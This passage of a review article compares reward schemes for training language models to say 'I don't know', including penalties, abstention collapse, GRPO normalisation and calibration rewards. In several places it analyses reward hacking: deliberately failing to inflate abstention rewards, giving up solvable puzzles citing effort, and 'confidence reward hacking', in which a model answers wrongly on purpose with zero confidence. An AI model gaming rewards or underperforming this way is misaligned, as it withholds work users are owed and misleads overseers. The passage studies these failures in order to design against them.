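| Prompt only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, two rewards | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, three rewards | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

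Compared with the two-reward model, the three-reward model gave 3.7 fewer right answers per 100 questions and 20.1 fewer wrong ones. If the two models would otherwise have answered alike, only about 16% of the extra abstentions replaced a right answer, so most of them look justified. The training also carried over to GSM8K, where the model abstained on 2.7% of problems and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before.

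Without retrieved documents, the gains were less even. The Qwen version abstained on more than two-thirds of the questions, averaged over four test sets. On one of them, Natural Questions, it answered 23.5% of the questions correctly and 25.0% incorrectly, so it would have scored slightly higher by abstaining on every question.

The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
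|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They recommend a reward of 0 because that model had the largest surplus of right answers over wrong ones. But this comparison values an abstention at 0. If abstentions are worth half a point, the model trained with 0.5 has the higher average score, 0.52 against 0.49. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 added 9.7 abstentions per 100 questions and removed 6.1 right answers, so the model seems to have given up questions it would have got right about 63% of the time. Declining these questions was a sensible response to the change, because raising the reward to 0.5 raises the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 75%.

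One variant went back to fixed labels. Before training, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each question, and if none was right, "I don't know" earned a reward of 1 on that question throughout training. The surplus of right over wrong answers fell from 37.2 points to 32.7. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changed, the same problem that affected supervised fine-tuning.

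### Training for different penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues, whose prompts had very little effect on finished models, trained a separate model for each penalty. Their training method, Reinforced Hesitation, scores responses with the same points as those prompts. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Penalty λ | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy |
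|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half of the errors and lost less than one right answer per 100 problems. The last increase in the penalty lost 19 right answers to avoid about 2.5 wrong ones, which is still worthwhile if an error really loses ten points.

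To check whether the models declined the right problems, the researchers gave the problems each model had declined to the model trained with no penalty, which almost never abstains. It solved 34% of the problems the λ = 1 model had declined and 75% of those the λ = 10 model had declined, compared with 88.5% of the whole set.

If each stricter model declined everything the more lenient one had declined, we can subtract one group from the next in these figures to calculate how often the no-penalty model solved the problems that only the stricter model declined. If the stricter model follows its threshold, those problems should have a chance of success between the two models' thresholds. The table also includes a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on medical exam questions from MedMCQA and tested both on MedMCQA and on MedQA, which it had not trained on.

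| Declined problems | Expected range | MATH | MedMCQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At λ = 1 | below 50% | 34% | 38% | 36% |
| Added at λ = 2 | 50–67% | 68% | 52% | 49% |
| Added at λ = 5 | 67–83% | 77% | 75% | 74% |
| Added at λ = 10 | 83–91% | 87% | – | – |

Every figure is inside its range or within about a point of it. This is the strongest evidence from any training study that models can learn to abstain according to their real chance of being right. The averages could still hide individual mistakes, and the answers come from a sibling model, not the one that abstained. Two runs, one with a penalty of 20 on logic puzzles and one with a penalty of 10 on the medical questions, are missing from the tables because the models ended up abstaining on nearly everything.

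But each model's caution is fixed by its training and doesn't adjust to the user's stakes. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model on all five penalties, stating the current one in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 points across the full range of stated penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A user would therefore have to choose the model that matches the stakes.

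Choosing among these models also compared well with filtering answers by stated confidence. The researchers trained another model to report a probability with each answer, then discarded answers whose probability fell below the threshold. With a penalty of 1, the two methods performed similarly. With a penalty of 10, the model trained on that penalty answered 62.9% of problems correctly and 2.8% incorrectly, while the confidence method had 42.7% correct and 2.6% incorrect after filtering.

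### Giving up on solvable puzzles

The model solved fewer logic puzzles when trained with a penalty of 1. Each puzzle describes islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, and the model must work out which are which. Qwen3-1.7B solved about 84% when trained with no penalty. With the penalty, it solved 77.5%, abstained on 19.5% and got 3% wrong.

When the researchers repeated a question until the λ = 1 model gave an answer, up to 64 times, its share of right answers rose to 92.5% and abstentions fell to 0.5%. Its answers to questions it had first declined were right about 79% of the time, well above the 50% threshold. The model could keep declining until an attempt went well, so this is not quite the same as forcing an answer. But it shows that, with more attempts, the model could solve many of the questions to which it had said "I don't know".

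Some of the more cautious models gave up on puzzles that should have been easy for them. The researchers list five examples where the λ = 10 model abstained. On two, the no-penalty model was right 86% to 88% of the time, which is below the 91% threshold for answering, so abstaining was correct. On the other three, the no-penalty model was right at least 98% of the time, yet the λ = 10 model abstained on 69% to 78% of its attempts. In one transcript, the λ = 10 model followed the same steps as the successful model but stopped shortly before the solution, citing "the time I've spent and the complexity".

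In 59% of the 44 abstentions that the researchers examined, the model gave time or effort as its reason. This is partly because the prompt told the models to answer "I don't know" if they couldn't reach a clear answer within 4,000 tokens, and the original model had run past the length limit on about 90% of the hard puzzles. A model that stops early may be fairly reporting that its budget is running out, or it may be using the loophole to save effort, and the transcripts look the same in both cases. Mohamadi and colleagues found similar wording in abstentions that avoided an error and in those that gave up a right answer.

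### Changing the reward for abstaining

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B on about 8,000 questions and tested them on roughly 100. They kept the reward for a wrong answer at −1 and varied the reward for "I don't know". Each cell below gives the percentages of MedMCQA questions that the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly and abstained on.

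| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, option offered | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Granite's abstentions jump from 7% to 78% between the second and third rewards. Its low accuracy helps explain the jump: it gets only about 47% of these questions right when it can't abstain. At that accuracy, a model that couldn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones should switch from answering everything to declining everything once the threshold passes 0.47, which happens between those two rewards. With the reward of 0, Granite did a little better than such a model, since about 70% of the few answers it still gave were right.

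Qwen's results support the method less. Its average score fell from 0.38 before training to 0.29 after it with the reward of 0, and also fell with both negative rewards. The score improved only with the reward of 0.3. With so few test questions, differences of this size could be chance, but they are no evidence that the training helped.

Before reinforcement learning, Granite almost never said "I don't know" on mathematics problems, and this kind of training can only strengthen responses that a model already produces. After training with a reward of −0.25, it never abstained, and got 66% right and 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned it on medical questions in which they had changed a random 30% of the answers to "I don't know". The final model, trained with a reward of −0.5, got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%.

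The researchers say this halved the errors while losing about ten points of accuracy, which is true compared with the untrained model. Compared with the model that skipped the extra step, it gave 31 fewer right answers per 100 problems and only 8 fewer wrong ones. Roughly four in five of its abstentions seem to have replaced a right answer, though with a reward of −0.5 it should have abstained only when its chance of being right was below one in four. Random labels teach a model to say "I don't know" regardless of what it knows. Labels based on the model's own mistakes, as in R-Tuning, led to even worse results, with 21% right, 34% wrong and 44% abstained. The researchers suspect that this fine-tuning contained too many "I don't know" answers, about 60%, for the model to recover.

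### Tying the reward to the success rate

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets the reward for abstaining separately for each question. During training, the model responds to each question eight times, and p̂ is the share of correct answers among the responses that attempt an answer. Abstaining avoids an expected loss of 1 − p̂ but gives up an expected gain of p̂, so its reward is the difference, 1 − 2p̂.

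| Success rate p̂ | Average reward for answering | Abstaining, fixed reward | Abstaining, TIAR's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In the table, answering becomes less valuable as questions get harder, so a model with a fixed reward of 0 already has reason to abstain on hard questions and answer easy ones. This seems to contradict Pan and colleagues' argument that the fixed reward treats all questions as equally difficult. Under both rules, the switch from abstaining to answering comes at a success rate of 0.5. TIAR doubles the difference in value between answering and abstaining.

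Putting the new reward directly into GRPO raises the group's average reward on hard questions, so a rare right answer stands out less and training reinforces it less. This version was 0.76 points less accurate than the one with the fixed reward. TIAR therefore runs GRPO's usual comparison with the fixed reward first, then adds 1 − 2p̂ for abstentions only. For example, if one response is right, three are wrong and four abstain, the comparison gives each abstention a boost of about 0.38. The success rate among the four attempted answers is 0.25, so TIAR adds another 0.5.

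The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on 656 CRAG questions and tested them on AbstentionBench, whose questions mostly concern missing or mistaken information, not gaps in a model's knowledge. For Llama, TIAR had a higher F1 score for abstention than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 test sets, and average accuracy was almost identical (72.6% against 72.7%). The abstract reports that TIAR had the best F1 in five of six categories, but this is true only if the two models' results are pooled and ties count as wins. The fixed reward seems to do about as well as TIAR, though each method had only one training run.

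A model could raise its average reward by failing on purpose. Suppose it has a 60% chance of being right on a question. If it answers all eight times, its average reward is 0.2. If it instead gives one deliberately wrong answer and abstains seven times, p̂ is 0, each abstention earns 1, and the average is (7 − 1)/8 = 0.75. By this measure, failing once earns more than answering honestly unless the chance of being right is above 87.5%. With the fixed reward, the same strategy would average −0.125.

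Ordinary training doesn't push a model towards this trick, because the wrong response gets −1, which makes it rarer, while the benefit goes to the other responses in its group. A model could exploit the rule only by deliberately writing bad answers to change its later behaviour, for example to strengthen a habit of declining questions on a particular subject. Pan and colleagues did not test for this. TIAR also adds no bonus when all eight responses abstain, so at least one must attempt an answer for the bonus to apply.

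Methods that measure knowledge before training are easier to exploit. In the TruthRL variant with fixed labels, a model that failed all 256 preliminary attempts at a question would afterwards earn as much for "I don't know" as for a right answer, without doing any work or being penalized for further wrong answers. R-Tuning's labels have the same weakness, since one wrong answer marks a question as unsure.

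### Checking the declined questions

Few of these studies checked whether the models could have answered the questions they declined. Mohamadi and colleagues did so most directly, with the no-penalty model. Wei and colleagues found that their model declined 84.5% of the difficult CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly. This shows that the model abstains when it should, but doesn't measure how often it declines questions it could answer. Zhang and colleagues gave the original model the questions that the R-Tuned model had chosen to answer, but not the ones it had rejected. The original model's high accuracy showed that the R-Tuned model was choosing questions the original could answer. Song, Jha and Pan and their colleagues report no comparable check.

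Even Mohamadi and colleagues' check used answers from a different but related model. Training with a penalty might weaken a model's ability to solve a problem, or it might change only the final reply. The related model's score can't distinguish the two, but making the trained model itself answer instead of abstaining could.

The models are also small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and almost all the questions are short factual or mathematical ones with a single checkable answer. Larger models may distinguish more sharply between questions they can answer correctly and those they can't, as the stronger of Jha and colleagues' two models seemed to. The success of ternary rewards in TruthRL and TIAR also doesn't show that such rewards are safe. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) derives from the reward itself how this training can collapse into abstaining on every question, and treats both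 successes as compatible with that result.

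## Why training can end in answering nothing

Two of the training runs above produced models that abstained on nearly every question, including many they could probably have answered. A rational test-taker facing the same penalty would still answer whenever its chance of being right was above the threshold. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a scoring rule that is right for such a test-taker can cause a model that learns by small adjustments to stop answering.

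### The gate

Che and colleagues picture the decision as a gate. For each question the model computes a number v, the log-odds of answering, and it answers with probability a = 1/(1 + e^−v). Training nudges v in whichever direction raises the average reward. If an answer would be right with probability p, the nudge is proportional to

a(1 − a) × [p − λ(1 − p)].

The bracket is the expected score for answering. It sets the direction of the training update, which is towards answering when p is above the threshold. The factor a(1 − a) sets the strength of the update. It is largest when the model answers half the time and almost zero when the model nearly always or nearly never answers. If the model answers only one time in 10,000, there are almost no answers for training to reward.

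Developers usually limit drift by subtracting a KL penalty, which grows as the model's behaviour departs from the original model's. A weight β sets the penalty's size. The penalty pulls a silent model back towards answering, but the pull is a(1 − a) × β × (v₀ − v), where v₀ is the original value of v, so the same factor a(1 − a) shrinks it.

Take a question the model gets right 95% of the time, with a penalty of 4.5. The threshold is 0.82, so the model should answer. Suppose it originally answered 88% of the time and β is 0.01.

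| Chance of answering | a(1 − a) | Reward's push towards answering | Pull back to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.00007 | 0.00001 |

The penalty for answering nothing is also small. For this model it is 2.1 × β, or about 0.02 points, compared with a penalty of 4.5 per error. If training measured the drift in the opposite direction, the penalty would grow without limit as answers disappeared, but standard training doesn't do this.

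### Three conditions for collapse

The reward in the table always pushes towards answering, so something else must drive v down on a question the model answers well. In Che and colleagues' analysis, this takes three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents the collapse:

- Answering every question loses points on average, because the model's average accuracy is below the threshold.
- The questions share the machinery that sets v, so lowering it on one question lowers it on others.
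- Abstaining is an action that the model takes during training instead of answering.

If each question had its own v, all but a few close calls would settle on the correct side of the threshold. When questions share machinery, losses on the hard ones can also lower v for the easy ones.

Suppose a fifth of the questions are easy, with 95% accuracy, and average accuracy over the whole set is 46%. With a penalty of 4.5, answering everything scores about −1.97 per question and answering nothing scores 0. The best possible policy answers only the easy fifth and scores about 0.15. Answering nothing therefore achieves more than 90% of the possible improvement over answering everything. The model can get that part quickly by lowering v for every question, but to get the rest it has to learn which questions are easy. By the time it has stopped answering, a(1 − a) is so small that it learns to tell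 them apart extremely slowly.

The average reward rises throughout, because each new abstention replaces an average loss of almost two points with zero. Che and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. A developer who watched only the reward would see an ordinary learning curve that rises and then flattens, while the coverage curve would show that the model was ceasing to answer.

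In a simulation, accuracy was 90% on half the questions and 20% on the other half. With a penalty of 4.5 and a strong internal signal of which half a question belonged to, the best policy answered 47% of the questions, but the model trained with the gate answered none. With a penalty of 1, the average accuracy of 55% was above the 50% threshold, and the model did not stop answering altogether.

### The live test

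Che and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on trivia questions with a penalty of 4.5. To meet the first condition, they built a training set with four hard questions for every easy one. The model got the hard questions right 15% to 35% of the time and the easy ones right at least 90% of the time. They restricted the first token of each response to two choices, one that began an answer and one that refused, so they could directly measure the model's chance of answering.

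On 500 easy questions held out from training, the median chance of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was no higher than 0.00002. When the researchers forced the models to answer these questions, 256 times each at several points in training, 94% to 97% of the answers were right.

Few of the earlier training studies required the trained model to answer the questions it had declined. Here, the models clearly kept the ability to answer but stopped using it. This is the purest form of loophole use, though nothing suggests that the models were hiding anything.

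The reward signal from the hard questions led the model to stop answering the easy ones too. When the researchers removed that signal in a control run with the same random samples, the median chance of answering easy questions stayed at 1.000 throughout. At the end of the original runs, the reward's gradient on a fixed batch of questions was exactly 0, and the pull from the KL penalty was below 0.000000001. In the control, the reward's gradient at the same step was 108.

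They also ran the test once with a 7-billion-parameter version of the model. Offering it the option to refuse had already cut the share of answerable questions it answered from 91% to 51%. The median chance of answering collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It recovered sometime between steps 6,310 and 7,943 and ended at 1.0. The average ended at only 0.65, so the model was probably still refusing about a third of the easy questions. The theory predicts a late recovery like this, because the model keeps learning very slowly to tell easy questions from hard ones, but few developers would wait 6,000 steps for it.

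The speed of the collapse is less significant than it seems because each training step was large. In the 7B control run, the median rose from 0.555 to 0.93 in the same ten steps. The proofs don't strictly cover a full language model, in which the same parameters produce both the refusals and the answers. The collapse still happened in the live runs, at least with a two-way choice at the first token. Refusals in free wording haven't been tested.

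### The same tipping point in arithmetic

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found a similar collapse without building a training set to cause it. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong one. Before training, 70.1% of the model's answers were right. At that accuracy, answering everything averages 0 points, the same as answering nothing, when 0.701 = 0.299λ, or λ ≈ 2.34.

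| Penalty | Multiple of 2.34 | Accuracy needed | Abstained after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

This is equivalent to Che and colleagues' first condition. They compare average accuracy with λ/(1 + λ), while Bottman and Oblomkov compare λ with p/(1 − p). Either comparison shows whether answering everything loses points.

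The outcome depended much more on this average than on the individual problems. Contrary to Chow's rule, the model trained with the largest penalty declined even the problems it had solved eight times out of eight before training. With the penalties below 2.34, it kept answering most of the problems where its chance of success was below the threshold, which also goes against the rule.

The run with a penalty of 2.93 should have collapsed by this reckoning, but it still answered 94% of the problems. Bottman and Oblomkov explain this as a race between two effects of training, which makes abstentions more common but also makes the model better at mathematics. Within 40 steps, the accuracy of its answers on the training problems had passed the 75% it needed. Accuracy rose by a similar amount in the runs with the smallest penalty, where the model hardly abstained, so the gain didn't come just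 from dropping hard problems. With the largest penalty, accuracy needed to reach 90% but only reached 77% to 80%, and the model had stopped answering by step 80 at the latest.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the race more directly on a logic task where the easy way out is to bluff instead of abstain. The model must say whether a goal follows from a list of rules. Answering "derivable" earns a fixed reward, even without a valid proof, while "underivable" earns a different reward if a checker accepts the supporting evidence. In the control runs, a lottery replaced the checker and rewarded "underivable" at random, at the rate the original model would have earned, so improving brought no extra reward. They compared nine matched pairs of runs in which bluffing earned more at the start. Five of the runs with a checker stayed honest and two were undecided, while all nine lottery runs ended in bluffing.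 They ran no lottery for abstention, so the explanation is less certain there.

When answering every question would lose points on average, training can collapse into answering nothing, but it doesn't always. In the competition mathematics runs described earlier, answering everything at a penalty of 10 would have lost about a quarter of a point per problem, yet the model trained with that penalty answered about two-thirds of them. The logic-puzzle run that collapsed had a penalty of 20, and answering everything would have lost about 2.4 points per puzzle. When the expected loss is small, the model seems to have time to learn which questions to decline.

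### How GRPO can erase the penalty

Many of these studies train with GRPO. The standard version subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. This division keeps the adjustments at a similar size across questions, but it can cancel the penalty.

Suppose a group has eight responses, and seven abstain while one answers. If the answer is right, it gets a reward of 1 and the abstentions get 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the answer gets an adjusted score of (1 − 0.125)/0.33 = 2.65. If the answer is wrong and the penalty is 9, the average is −1.125 and the standard deviation is 2.98, so the adjusted score is (−9 + 1.125)/2.98 = −2.65. The wrong answer counts as much as the right one, despite the larger penalty. The same happens with any penalty, because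 multiplying the only non-zero reward multiplies the standard deviation by the same amount.

When answers are this rare, training therefore behaves as if λ were 1, and the threshold moves to 50%. With a stated penalty of 4.5, the model should decline a question it would get right 70% of the time, but this version of GRPO teaches it to answer. When answers are common, the penalty still has some effect, and training moves the model toward abstaining. Che and colleagues calculate that these effects balance when the model answers about one time in G, where G is the number of responses in a group. The developer's choice of group size, which is unrelated to the stakes, would then determine how often the model abstains on such questions.

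If the model abstains in all eight responses in a group, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. At an answering rate of one in 1,000, this happens in 99.2% of groups. Some methods discard these groups and sample again until they get an answer. Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't help when the total number of responses is fixed, because it uses more samples on each step to get the same expected adjustment.

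They confirmed that the penalty is lost by exact calculation and by training a four-parameter gate on top of an unchanged language model. The full-model runs, like those of Bottman and Oblomkov, used a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The division therefore can't have caused the collapses in these runs, but the runs also don't show how it affects a full model.

### Why some ternary rewards did not collapse

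The ternary rewards in TruthRL and TIAR reduced errors without making the models stop answering. Che and colleagues give two reasons. First, both studies set λ to 1, so turning the penalty into 1 changes nothing. Second, answering every question may not have lost points on their training data, especially where the model received retrieved documents. The earlier figures for TruthRL's Llama model narrowly support the second reason, because with documents and before training, it gave slightly more right answers than wrong ones. Without documents, TruthRL's Qwen model ended up abstaining on most questions. Pan and colleagues trained TIAR on questions from the same collection.

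Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, used the ternary reward on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and describe an "abstention trap". Early in training, most of the groups that contained any abstentions contained only abstentions and wrong answers. Training on such groups reinforces abstention, as in the earlier example, before the model has had a chance to find right answers. They report that models often ended up abstaining on everything. In their final comparison, however, the models trained this way still answered some questions:

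| Natural Questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 3.1 8B:* prompt only | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| *Llama 3.1 8B:* two rewards | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| *Llama 3.1 8B:* three rewards | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| *Qwen2.5 7B:* prompt only | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| *Qwen2.5 7B:* two rewards | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| *Qwen2.5 7B:* three rewards | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |

Both models started below the break-even point of 50%. Training with two rewards raised Llama above it but left Qwen far below, and it was Qwen that abstained on 83% of questions when trained with three rewards. This is the pattern we would expect from the race.

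Abstaining on 83% of questions is not in itself a fault. If the two-reward Qwen model would also get right the 11.9% of questions that the three-reward model got right, it would be right on about 30% of those the three-reward model declined. For Llama, it would be about 40%. Both are below the threshold for answering at λ = 1, so abstaining was the better choice on average. The better evidence for a trap is that Gao and colleagues found that abstention rose sharply early in training while accuracy fell.

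The remedy has two stages. The first uses the ordinary two-way reward on part of the data, so that the model practises answering. In the second, abstaining earns 1 if no response in the group is right and −1, the same as a wrong answer, if any is. Llama then got 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong. Compared with the ternary reward, that is 7.8 more right answers and 5.2 more wrong ones per 100 questions, which is an improvement if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses less than 1.5.

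The new reward also implicitly lowers the threshold for answering. When the other seven responses in a group of eight all attempt an answer, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining if the chance of being right is above about 20%. That threshold suits a penalty of 0.25 for wrong answers, and a developer who wants a more cautious model would have to change the reward rule.

### Paying too much for honesty

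Raising the reward for the honest response to prevent bluffing is safe only up to a limit, which Bottman and Oblomkov found on a programming task. Two models of 3 to 4 billion parameters had to judge whether a short Python program was correct. Answering "correct" always earned a fixed reward, even if the program contained a bug. Answering "buggy" earned a different reward, but only if the model also gave an input on which the program failed. At the break-even ratio of the two rewards, a model did equally well on a faulty program whether it bluffed by answering "correct" or looked for the bug.

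| | First model (Qwen2.5-Coder) | Second model (Phi-3.5-mini) |
|---|---|---|
| *Correct programs called correct:* before training | 80% | 74% |
| *Correct programs called correct:* twice the break-even ratio | 79% | 78% |
| *Correct programs called correct:* three times | 45% | 52% |
| *Buggy programs called buggy:* three times | 93% | 87% |

At three times the break-even ratio, the models caught nearly all the bugs but also called about half of the correct programs buggy, although doing so earned nothing. This happened because an adjustment made on one kind of program also shifts the verdict on the other. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this effect on a scale where 1 means the verdict shifts as much on the other kind as on the same kind, and found values between 0.89 and 1.08. When they trained the first model on buggy programs alone, it called every program buggy by step 30.

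These measurements also make Che and colleagues' second condition more believable, since they show that verdicts on different questions change almost together inside real models. Something similar could happen with "unknown" if training rewarded it too much on undetermined questions. In Song and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on solvable problems fell when half of the training problems were unsolvable, which looks like this effect. But nobody has measured such a ceiling for abstention.

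Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a large reward and cutting it once the model's success rate has risen enough. On the harder version of their logic task, models prepared this way gave the honest verdict at least 67% of the time. Under the same reward, unprepared models fell to between 4% and 15%. The equivalent for abstention, which they did not test, would be to start with a small penalty and raise it only when the model's accuracy has passed the next threshold.

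### Always answer, and report a confidence

Che and colleagues would take "unknown" out of training. The model answers every question and reports the probability that its answer is right. Only when people use the trained system does a program withhold answers whose reported probability is below the threshold.

To make honest reports pay, the training needs a proper scoring rule. The usual choice is the *Brier score*, the quadratic rule already familiar from peer grading. It is the squared difference between the reported probability c and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right:

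- If it reports 1.0, its expected score is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30.
- If it reports 0.5, its expected score is 0.25.
- If it reports 0.7, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

In general, the expected score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p). The reported value c affects only the first term, which is smallest when c equals p.

With this arrangement, the push on the report is 2(p − c), which depends on how wrong the report is and not on how often the model answers. Every response contains an answer for the checker to grade, so the model always gets feedback it can learn from. The dead zone came back in simulation when Che and colleagues made the Brier score flat below the threshold, so that a report of 0.1 scored the same as one of 0.6. The learned confidence fell to 0.7499, just under the threshold of 0.75, and stayed there.

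Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained models in much the same way. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score of the model's stated confidence. A right answer given with 0.9 confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 0.9 confidence and −0.01 at 0.1.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. To measure calibration, they grouped the answers by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between each group's confidence and accuracy.

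| | Rewarded for right answers only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| *HotpotQA:* accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| *HotpotQA:* calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| *Six other test sets:* accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| *Six other test sets:* calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |

RLCR training hardly changed accuracy, but it made the model's stated confidence far more truthful, even on kinds of questions absent from training. Stated confidence was less impressive at ranking answers, which matters for choosing the ones to withhold. Given one right and one wrong HotpotQA answer, the RLCR model gave the right one higher confidence 69% of the time. The ordinary model's stated confidence did no better than chance, but the average probability it assigned to the words of its answer was higher for the right one 72% of the time.

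Che and colleagues also tried their fix on the trivia questions that the 1.5B model had learned not to answer. They trained a small extra component to estimate the model's confidence from its internal state. The share of questions the model would answer once a confidence threshold was applied rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In the single run with the 7B model, the share ended at 98% and accuracy at 94%.

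One model trained like this can serve users with different stakes, because changing the threshold requires no new training. The penalty-trained models of Mohamadi and colleagues couldn't do that, but in their comparison, the model trained on a penalty of 10 did much better than filtering by stated confidence. If a developer knows the stakes in advance and the penalty doesn't cause a collapse, training directly for those stakes may still work better.

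### Failing on purpose and saying so

Scoring a model only on its stated confidence creates another loophole. If the model has probability p of being right and reports it honestly, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 when p is 30%. The model can lower this to 0, the best possible score, by giving a worthless answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0, which is perfectly calibrated.

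Adding a reward for right answers closes the loophole only if the reward is large enough. Failing on purpose always earns 0, and the table gives the average reward for an honest attempt with an accurate confidence report.

| Chance of being right | Brier score only | 1 point for a right answer, Brier counted twice | RLCR | 2 points for a right answer, Brier counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
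| 30% | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 1.71 |

If the reward is the Brier score alone, failing on purpose scores better than any uncertain attempt. If the reward adds correctness but counts the Brier score twice, failing on purpose still scores better than any attempt with less than a 50% chance of being correct. Under RLCR, which counts the Brier score once, an honest attempt with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p², so it always does at least as well as failing on purpose.

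Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, observed the loophole in practice and call it confidence reward hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on four collections of questions with a range of rewards. With the Brier score alone, accuracy fell to 0.03% or less on all of them. Counting it twice had more selective effects. These are the accuracies on questions from HotpotQA with two of the supplied paragraphs removed:

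| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier score counted twice | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score counted once (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

The losses were proportionally largest on the hard questions, as the table of rewards predicts. In some responses the model wrote "Unknown" and gave a confidence of 0, even though abstention had been removed from the permitted actions. The grader counted "Unknown" as wrong, which made it the easiest reliable way to fail.

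The theory doesn't predict when a model will find the trick. On one collection of mathematics problems, the doubled Brier score left accuracy almost unchanged, even on hard problems that the model got right only about a third of the time. On another, it drove accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty.

Weighting correctness and the Brier score equally was enough to prevent the hacking in these experiments, but Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness strictly more weight, and they used twice as much. When a model goes from solving 0% of a certain kind of problem to solving 10%, it gains only 0.01 points with equal weights, compared with 0.11 when correctness has double weight.

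The repair has been tested much less than the loopholes it is meant to close. Che and colleagues read the confidence from inside the model, so they haven't shown that their version works when the model must state its confidence, as RLCR requires. Their results also depend on a program that can mark each answer right or wrong. A language model acting as judge might give partial credit to a hedged answer, and training would then reward hedging.

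It is also unclear how a model that always answers should handle a question when the available information doesn't determine the answer. Tan and colleagues describe two possibilities. The model could reply "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or it could guess, report a confidence near 0 and point out what is missing. If the answer key accepts "not enough information", the first reply earns full marks when it is true. If the key marks every such reply wrong, the model has to guess, and readers can't tell from its low confidence whether the facts are missing or the model just doesn't know them.

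## Comparing what models say with what they know

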